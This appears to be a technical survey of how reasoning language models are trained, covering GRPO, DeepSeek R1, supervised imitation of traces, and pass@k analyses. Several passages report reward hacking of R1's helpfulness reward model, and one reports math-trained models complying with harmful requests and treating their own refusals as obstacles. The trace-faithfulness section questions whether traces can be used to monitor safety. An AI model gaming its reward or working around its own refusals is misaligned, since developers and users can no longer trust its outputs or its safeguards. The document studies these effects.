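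Dividing by the standard deviation makes very easy and very hard questions count for more. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.24 with one success and 0.5 with eight, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much in the first case. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, and the advantages in the puzzle example become 0.75 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-weight model in 27 hours on eight GPUs, and the model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME.

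The length bias matters beyond efficiency because people often take growing traces as a sign that a model is learning to reason more deeply, when some of the growth may come from the formula. It is hard to say how much of this applies to R1-Zero, since the R1 paper writes the objective with a single ratio per rollout and no division by length. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the bias is a likely cause if responses get longer and accuracy does not improve.

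### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding model-written text. But some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, and the data included mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on a good deal of written reasoning. The claim that R1-Zero learned "without examples" therefore applies only to its training after pretraining.

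R1-Zero's final AIME score was 77.9%, while human contestants averaged 37.8%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the model's score to 86.7%. Accuracy improved most on hard problems, rising from about 55% to 90% on the most difficult level of MATH. Accuracy on the easy levels reached its ceiling early.

Traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although longer traces earned no extra reward. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, length and accuracy jumped. This suggests the extra room was useful, and fits the argument that harder problems need more sequential steps. DeepSeek also counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became frequent after step 8,000.

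DeepSeek presents reflection as a behaviour that R1-Zero discovered by itself, and prints a trace in which the model stops partway through its algebra to note an "aha moment". Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour, including the words "aha" and "wait", in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but in their analysis more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a behaviour the base model already had. Whether it can also create abilities that the base model lacks is a separate question that requires other experiments.

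R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages, and the model did poorly on general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage on benchmarks including LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model to judge how well answers meet general requests.

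| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on thousands of conversational traces | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | New fine-tuning on reasoning and general text | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
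| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of task, adding learned reward models | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

After training to imitate a small set of readable traces, Dev1 scored almost 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the AIME, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss. The final R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero on that contest and lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The longer pipeline mainly improved programming and general usefulness.

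The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the learned reward models only in the final 400. In a separate test with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its developers didn't intend. The whole programme, from R1-Zero to R1, cost about $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the base model.

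### Rewarding results or steps

A process reward model scores each step of a trace for correctness. Giving the whole trace a single score may seem wasteful when it is 10,000 tokens long. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) is the best-known early work on process reward models, which for a time seemed the natural way to train reasoning.

*DeepSeekMath* describes how to combine a model that scores each step with GRPO. The software normalises the step scores across the group, then gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If a trace has three steps with normalised scores of 0.5, −1.5 and 1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third 1. Training then makes the second step less likely and the third more likely, whereas an outcome reward would have pushed all three in the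 same direction.

Early in the work on R1, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which grade individual reasoning steps, but decided against using them for large-scale training. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to grade, since automatic labels were not reliable enough and human labels are too slow to produce in bulk. A learned grader also makes reward hacking likely, so the developer has to keep retraining it. Checking final answers against an answer key avoids these problems. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for picking the best of several finished answers, and it cautioned that its failure does not prove the approach cannot work.

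That caution was reasonable, because researchers are still pursuing the idea where they can check steps without a learned grader. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a model breaks a logical argument into intermediate judgments and proofs, a formal verifier checks them, and the model is rewarded for both the individual steps and the overall result. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) keeps GRPO and adds a reward for progress over segments of a rollout. But formal checking only works where the steps can be stated formally, which leaves out most of what people ask models to do. For mathematics and code, results are easy to check, and rewarding them seems to have been enough.

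### Tasks without an answer key

RLVR doesn't directly apply to summaries, essays or advice, because they have no single right answer. One option is to train a reward model to judge the answers. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons its V3 model made between pairs of answers. This led to the reward hacking described above.

Another option uses the many datasets that pair a question with a good written answer. A program usually can't tell whether a differently worded answer is as good, but it can measure how well a trace helps the model predict the answer in the dataset. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call their version Native Reasoning Training (NRT) in *Native Reasoning Models*.

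The model reads a question x and writes a trace z. The software then appends the reference answer to the trace, and the model computes the probability of each answer token, c₁ to c_T, given the question, the trace and the preceding answer tokens. A function f combines these probabilities into a reward, R(z) = f(c₁, …, c_T). The software subtracts the reward for an empty trace and sets any negative result to zero. It then compares the resulting rewards within a group of traces for the same question, as in GRPO. The update makes the more helpful traces more probable and also trains the model to predict the reference answer after the trace. This method doesn't require written examples of reasoning or a verifier to judge answers.

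The choice of f, the function that combines the token probabilities into a reward, matters a great deal. For example, a reference answer might have nine easy tokens with probability 0.99 and one hard token with probability 0.1. If a good trace raises the hard token's probability to 0.5, the arithmetic mean rises only from 0.90 to 0.94, and small random changes in the easy tokens can hide the improvement. The geometric mean rises from 0.79 to 0.92. NRT's most successful variant weights each token by the negative logarithm of its probability without a trace. This gives the hard token 96% of the weight, so the weighted average rises from 0.13 to 0.52.

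Wang and colleagues compared these choices on three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, training each on the same 200,000 question–answer pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary supervised fine-tuning averaged 46.0 over nine benchmarks. RLPR, an earlier method that uses the arithmetic mean, averaged 50.8, and the weighted variant of NRT averaged 56.2. On GSM8K, the three methods scored 29.0, 65.0 and 76.0. The differences were small on questions that mostly test factual knowledge.

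Unlike NRT, RLPR failed, and its traces became shorter and repetitive during training on both Llama models that the researchers tracked. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic mean in RLPR's reward, which can score a nearly empty trace well as long as the easy tokens stay probable, and so gives the model little incentive to write a fuller one.

These results don't yet show that NRT works for essays or advice. All nine benchmarks have answers or instructions that a program can check, although the training data did not need to be checkable. The method also rewards only reasoning that leads to the answer in the dataset, so a trace that leads to a different good answer may get no reward. *DARL* (2026), a related method that works without a verifier, is designed to encourage diverse answers.

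### What the reward leaves out

In all these methods except process rewards, the trace changes the reward only by changing the result. Two traces that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same reward on average, even if one is a sound derivation and the other contains a false statement, omits the consideration that decided the matter, or uses shorthand that no reader could follow.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) calls reasoning verifiable if another model can get from the question and the trace to the same answer, and causally important if the answer depends on it. A model can earn full outcome reward without its reasoning having either property, for instance on a problem it could have solved in a single forward pass. On harder problems, it has to write down the intermediate results it needs, but they only have to be in a form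 that the model itself can use.

Developers can add rewards based on the trace, as DeepSeek did for R1. Besides the reward for keeping to one language, DeepSeek used a safety reward model that scored the whole response, including the trace. Its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. These rewards can make a trace more pleasant or less harmful to read, but they don't check whether it matches the computation that produced the answer.

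The KL penalty is the only part of the GRPO objective that could keep the trace close to the language of pretraining, and developers have weakened or dropped it. DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty only discouraged drift from a recent version of the model. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues leave it out because it is usually meant to keep a model near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and a program that checks final answers stays accurate however strange the trace becomes.

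## Supervised training on written reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the wording of reasoning traces, which an outcome reward does not take into account. Developers use SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning or, for many smaller models, as a replacement for it.

### The loss for imitating a trace

Each training example consists of a prompt x and a text y, which is a trace followed by an answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces:

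L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Here E is the average over the examples in the dataset. A token the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one it gives probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least likely tokens contribute most.

The loss is a sum over tokens and gives the answer no special weight. If the trace has 5,000 tokens and the answer has 50, the trace supplies 99% of the terms. Yu and colleagues describe SFTKey, a method that leaves the trace out of the loss so that long reasoning does not outweigh the answer.

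Imitation and reward also have different optima. Suppose a tenth of the example texts for some kind of problem end in a wrong answer. The imitation loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the dataset's, so a perfect imitator would also be wrong a tenth of the time. A model maximizes expected reward by never writing texts that end in a wrong answer, and any mixture of correct texts scores equally well. However, imitation can teach a model to write a text that it would otherwise almost never produce, and so would almost never be rewarded for.

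A model trained on written traces learns to predict each token after someone else's text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Traces that contain a failed attempt and a recovery probably help, since they show some ways to continue after an error.

### From STaR to the cold start

People write good reasoning slowly, so *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) has a model write its own. The method needs only a few worked examples and a set of questions with known answers. After seeing the examples, the model writes a trace and an answer for every question, and a program keeps the traces that end in the right answer. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it. The developer fine-tunes the model on both sets of traces and repeats the process.

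The hints let the model learn from questions it cannot yet solve, but they also train it to write derivations towards a conclusion it already had. The loop works only if the model has some initial ability, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had too little even for arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because a bad trace reaches the right answer half the time. Reasoning models are now trained mainly with reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which also learn from failed rollouts. STaR's filter is still widely used under the name rejection sampling, which means generating many texts and keeping those with correct answers.

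A "cold start" is a round of imitation before reinforcement learning. Part of its purpose is to teach the model a consistent output format, because a program can reward an answer only if it can find it. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning stabilised the format of their model's output, and that reinforcement learning needed this to achieve its gains.

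Too much imitation at this stage can make the model's rollouts nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Yu and colleagues report that newer methods therefore soften the loss so that alternatives keep some of their probability, for instance by training harder on tokens where the model is uncertain.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the traces, a program usually discards those with wrong answers, and a weaker model (the student) learns to predict the rest. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 texts, roughly three quarters of them reasoning traces, and used no reinforcement learning on the students. The student built on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model reached only 50%, even with the improvements in *DAPO*. For a model of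 this size, distillation was cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning, although the teacher had to be trained first.

Fine-tuning can also work with much less data. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces, which raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%. They got similar results with traces from another open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, when they trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. They take this as a sign that the student learns how to organise its work more than it learns new knowledge.

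In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 questions, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, with traces from a Google reasoning model. Their 32-billion-weight student solved 50% of the AIME problems. "Budget forcing", in which software ends the trace at a limit or adds the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop, raised this to 57%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain was two problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the apparent link between longer traces and better scores came mainly, if not only, from cutting traces short. This lowers the score, so scores appear to rise with length up to the full trace.

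Ye and colleagues made the same case for small datasets in *LIMO* (2025), reporting an AIME score of 57.1% with 817 examples. A natural interpretation is that the student model could already reason and only needed to be shown the form. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes the capability as "latent in pretrained weights". Consistent with this, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen3 base models on the same 20,480 mathematics traces in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, and the smallest and weakest, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse on every benchmark.

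Later work has surpassed these recipes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team replaced its original traces with R1's in s1.1. Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, less than half the size of the s1 student, reached 66.0% on the same AIME. They also found that repetition matters more than the early work suggested. With the same compute, eight passes through 2,500 traces gave 61.7%, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 48.0%.

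### Traces about a written policy

*Deliberative Alignment*, published in December 2024 by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, used imitation to teach a model safety rules. The researchers put a safety policy into the prompt and had a reasoning model respond to requests, so that its traces cited and applied the relevant rules. A second model, also given the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the remaining examples, so the model had to recall the rules in its trace. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the grading model was given the answers but not the traces.

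Traces on a harmless subject can have the opposite effect. Ren and colleagues trained student models on mathematics alone, then tested them on harmful requests. The models complied far more often than before training, and much more often than models trained on the same problems and final solutions without the traces. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67% of responses after training on full traces, 31% after training on solutions only, and 6% from the base model. The traces, rather than the mathematics, therefore caused most of the increase in compliance. The researchers suspect that long traces teach persistence, and that the trained model then treats its own refusal as an obstacle to work around.

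### Does imitation generalise?

For much of 2025, researchers summed up the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes". Its experiments used tasks whose rules could be changed between training and testing. In one, the model combines four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model solved 11.5% of the altered problems at the start, 15.0% after reinforcement learning and 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

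The fall to 1.3% seems to reflect a model that keeps writing "north" whatever the instructions say, more than a loss of spatial skill. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) tried to fix this kind of failure by varying the instructions during training, and the fine-tuned models could then follow new ones. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped on harder tasks. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks.

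Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a more realistic comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only, once by imitating a larger model's traces and once by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Both methods made it much better at mathematics. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 with imitation. Imitation also changed the model's token probabilities far more than reinforcement learning did, including on subjects unrelated to mathematics.

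Ren and colleagues used the same base model and the same kind of data. They also saw weak transfer after one pass through the traces, but they kept training. Scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered, and they exceeded the base model's on most tests.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics only | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues: base model | 13.0 | 42.6 | 69.2 |
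| Imitation | 52.0 | 55.9 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Ren and colleagues: base model | 14.7 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Imitation, one pass | 48.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Imitation, eight passes | 66.0 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Response length followed the same course, rising sharply early in training, when the model made many unproductive attempts, and falling as accuracy recovered. A researcher who stopped training early would have had a model that wrote long responses but had not yet learned to make them useful.

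The quality of the examples made as much difference as the number of passes. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training it on traces from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised its AIME score to 41.7%. The Countdown traces contain no mathematics beyond the four basic operations, but they include a lot of trying, checking and backtracking.

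Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the effect of the amount of training data. Reinforcement learning usually uses several rollouts per problem (eight in their experiments), while supervised fine-tuning uses one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. The base model averaged 33.8 on these tasks, and reinforcement learning raised the average to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem scored lower than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, came close to its score. Fine-tuning on about 138,000 rollouts, the same total number as in reinforcement learning, matched it, even though 98,000 of them ended in wrong answers.

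The best mixture in that study took 90% of its texts from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that a developer could have skipped that training. Some of the reported failures may also be due to the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, guessing should score about 10%, but one of Hou and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored 1.1%, probably because it gave its answers in a form the scoring program did not recognise.

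These results contradict the slogan as a general law. Ren and colleagues even found that imitation outperformed GRPO on five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same problems and number of updates, though not the same total computation. A narrower claim does seem to hold, that a short round of imitation on another model's traces is more likely to damage unrelated abilities than reinforcement learning is.

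### Do the training traces have to be correct?

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tests whether errors in example reasoning harm a model trained on it, using a task where a program can check every step. The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solves it by repeatedly exploring the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The algorithm prints a line each time it adds a cell to its list of cells to explore or finishes with one, and these lines form the trace. The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and the correct path. A program then replayed the traces that the trained models wrote and rejected any with an illegal operation.

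They also trained models on swapped data, in which every maze keeps its correct path but is paired with the trace of a different maze. The trace is still a proper A* search, but it is unrelated to the maze it accompanies. In a later test, they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 mazes with traces in ordinary English.

| Model and training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
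|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, corridors without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| | Longer corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| From scratch, cave-like grids | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| | Caves carved by a random walk | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Pretrained, corridors without loops | Same kind | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| | Longer corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |

The numbers are the percentage of mazes for which the model gave a valid path. Training small models on irrelevant traces worked about as well as training them on correct ones, and sometimes much better, although none of the traces these models wrote was valid. Accuracy fell when only some of the correct traces were swapped for irrelevant ones, and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent training text matters more than correct text.

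A swapped trace cannot record the search for the path that follows it. But it does give the network thousands of extra positions in which to compute, as filler dots do, and this may be why it helps. Training a model on the same number of dots would help test this explanation.

Models trained on correct traces did not always write valid ones. On familiar corridor mazes, 97.7% of their correct paths followed a valid trace, but this fell to 51.8% on the hardest mazes, which needed longer searches than any in training. Further training with GRPO raised one model's accuracy on cave-like grids from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among its correct answers dropped from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the corridor mazes, validity stayed near 98%, so rewarding correct paths does not always make traces less valid, though it does not directly reward valid traces.

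*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found the same divergence in grade-school mathematics. Right answers and valid traces nearly coincided on problems like those in training but diverged on longer ones. More than half of the invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because they misused the relations given in the problem.

Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces written in ordinary language by QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in various ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They averaged each model's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

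| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Same number of traces, all with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct, without sentences containing words such as "wait" | 63.0 |
| Correct, with the steps in random order | 56.1 |
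| Correct, with the steps deleted and only the written solution left | 49.5 |

Wrong numbers did little harm until every digit was random, while shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit. This is compatible with the maze results, since a swapped trace keeps its steps in order. But the student had learned arithmetic long before and did not need these examples to teach it. The experiment shows that a capable model can use texts full of false sums to learn when to check and backtrack, but not that it could solve problems while writing false sums itself.

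In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters often learned more from other models' traces, all with wrong final answers, than from correct human solutions. According to the paper, these traces are easier to learn because they are closer to what the model being trained would write anyway, and many of their steps are right even though the final answer is wrong.

### The case against reading traces as thoughts

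Several of the researchers behind the maze experiments conclude from them that people should not treat a trace as a model's thoughts or as an explanation of its answer (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*). They argue that outcome rewards do not depend on whether the steps are valid, and that the text would resemble the human reasoning in the training data whether or not the model computes anything similar. They see no grounds for inferring a sudden insight when R1 writes "aha", because the only difference at the next forward pass is one more token in the input.

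Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees a trace has an interpretable meaning, though they don't rule it out. They suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if people can't understand it. They also see a practical danger, because in an experiment, people who saw a trace or a summary of it trusted the answer more, whether or not it was correct. They therefore want users to verify solutions directly, and advise against relying on traces to monitor safety.

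Small transformers trained on mazes may not represent large pretrained models. A maze model begins with random weights and a vocabulary of 944 symbols, so the trace has only the meaning that the training data gives it, whereas a pretrained model already uses words in roughly the way people do. The Qwen3-8B results reported by Valmeekam and colleagues support this concern, although they describe those results as largely consistent with the rest. Swapped traces did no better than training on paths alone in four of the five kinds of maze, and correct traces came out ahead in four of five. On the longer corridors, the gap between correct and swapped traces was more than 20 points.

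The reply does not address all the evidence from Kambhampati and colleagues. They also cite a question-answering experiment in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models learned more from incorrect traces than from correct ones. In related work, R1's long traces were the best material for training a student model, but human readers rated them the least interpretable. Their claim that readable examples lowered R1's accuracy is weaker, because on the AIME it holds only for R1's early versions, not for the finished model.

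These experiments establish that a correct answer is poor evidence of a valid trace, particularly on unfamiliar problems. Whether the model uses what it writes is a separate question, because the maze checker rejects a whole trace for one illegal step, even if the answer depends on intermediate results in that trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* states that its experiments do not measure whether a trace is a faithful record of the computation. The timing of intermediate values in Brauer and colleagues' experiments suggests a closer connection between the trace and the computation in large models. The position is most convincing as a warning that anyone who wants to rely on a trace needs evidence beyond its plausible wording.

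### Copied phrases

Models clearly inherit some of that wording from their training examples. R1 and the Qwen3 models commonly open their traces with "Okay", and so do the public datasets that developers have built from such traces. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this word can trigger reasoning. Qwen3-8B solved 21.3% of the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 with a prompt format that suppresses the trace, 55.3% when they kept that format but added "Okay" at the start of the response, and 71.6% in its normal reasoning mode. The habit comes from the training examples rather than the design of the network, since in a model whose training traces began with "We need", "We" had this effect instead.

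A student model can also learn the style of reasoning traces without learning to reason better. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a student on traces with two thirds of their steps removed. After training, the student used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell slightly.

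## What reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities

Reinforcement learning clearly raises scores, but a higher score could mean either that the model has gained a new ability or that it uses an existing one more reliably.

### Sharpening and expansion

Researchers call it sharpening when reinforcement learning raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, and expansion when the trained model solves problems the base model could not. The definition of expansion needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every text some probability above zero and would eventually write any solution by chance.

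A measure called pass@k sets that limit. It is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while researchers often treat pass@k with k in the hundreds as a measure of which problems a model can solve at all, its "reasoning boundary". The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

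| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model's first answer is right 13 times as often as the base model's. If 256 attempts can be checked automatically, the base model is the better choice, because it almost always solves both problems. Training sharpened the model on problem A, but the model lost the ability to solve problem B. Training would have expanded the model's abilities if the trained model could solve a third problem that the base model fails in nearly every set of 256 attempts.

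### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots pass@k curves for open models before and after RLVR.

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
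| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with more attempts, usually when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Over one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

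Several further checks also suggested sharpening. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's traces, though this was tested on only two problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's still left it behind the base model at large k. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k, as one would expect if it had learned new solutions by imitating R1.

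Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR methods can achieve. They suggested that longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment over many turns might change this.

### Lucky guesses

If a problem has 30 possible answers, a program that picks one at random is right 3.3% of the time, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries is right, is 99.98%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) found a similar case in a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the base model's pass@k reached 100%.

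They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 14.9% of them at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Cover@τ is a better guide to practical usefulness, but it partly measures something that isn't in dispute, since both sides already agree that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable. In the invented example, Cover@0.2 rises from 0% to 50% and doesn't show that the model has stopped solving problem B.

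Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still allowed many attempts per problem (large k) but counted an attempt only if both the trace and the answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each trace several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. By this measure, the model from *DAPO* outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on easier contests, and it had none on Minerva.

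Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time, unsound ones 30%, and half of all traces are sound. The average reward is then 0.6, with sound traces averaging 0.3 above it and unsound ones 0.3 below. Training therefore favours sound traces overall. The effect depends on sound reasoning succeeding more often, and it can be slow. In their training run, many right answers to easy questions still had flawed traces after 180 steps.

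Guessing does not explain all of the crossing, however. Yue and colleagues had read the traces for the AIME problems that their models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one correct trace for five of the six problems with a clear verdict, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. But the programming evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported a persistent lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench.

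### New solutions and forgotten ones

Another reply was that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. The ProRL team, which developed a method of prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier runs often covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

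Gains and losses can coexist because an average doesn't show which problems changed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, traced the losses to which problems drive the updates. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is below 1 by only about one part in 10¹⁵. More training on such a problem cannot raise its pass@256, but still concentrates probability on the traces the model already favours. Pass@256 can improve only on problems where all eight rollouts fail, and standard GRPO provides no learning signal on those.

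Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems where every sampled attempt failed, and penalized those attempts to make them less likely, pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's.

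They then built a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to problems the model hasn't solved and skips those it solves often. The table compares BBG with the base model and, for pass@256, also with a plain policy gradient.

| Benchmark | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: BBG | Pass@256: base | Pass@256: plain policy gradient | Pass@256: BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
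| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

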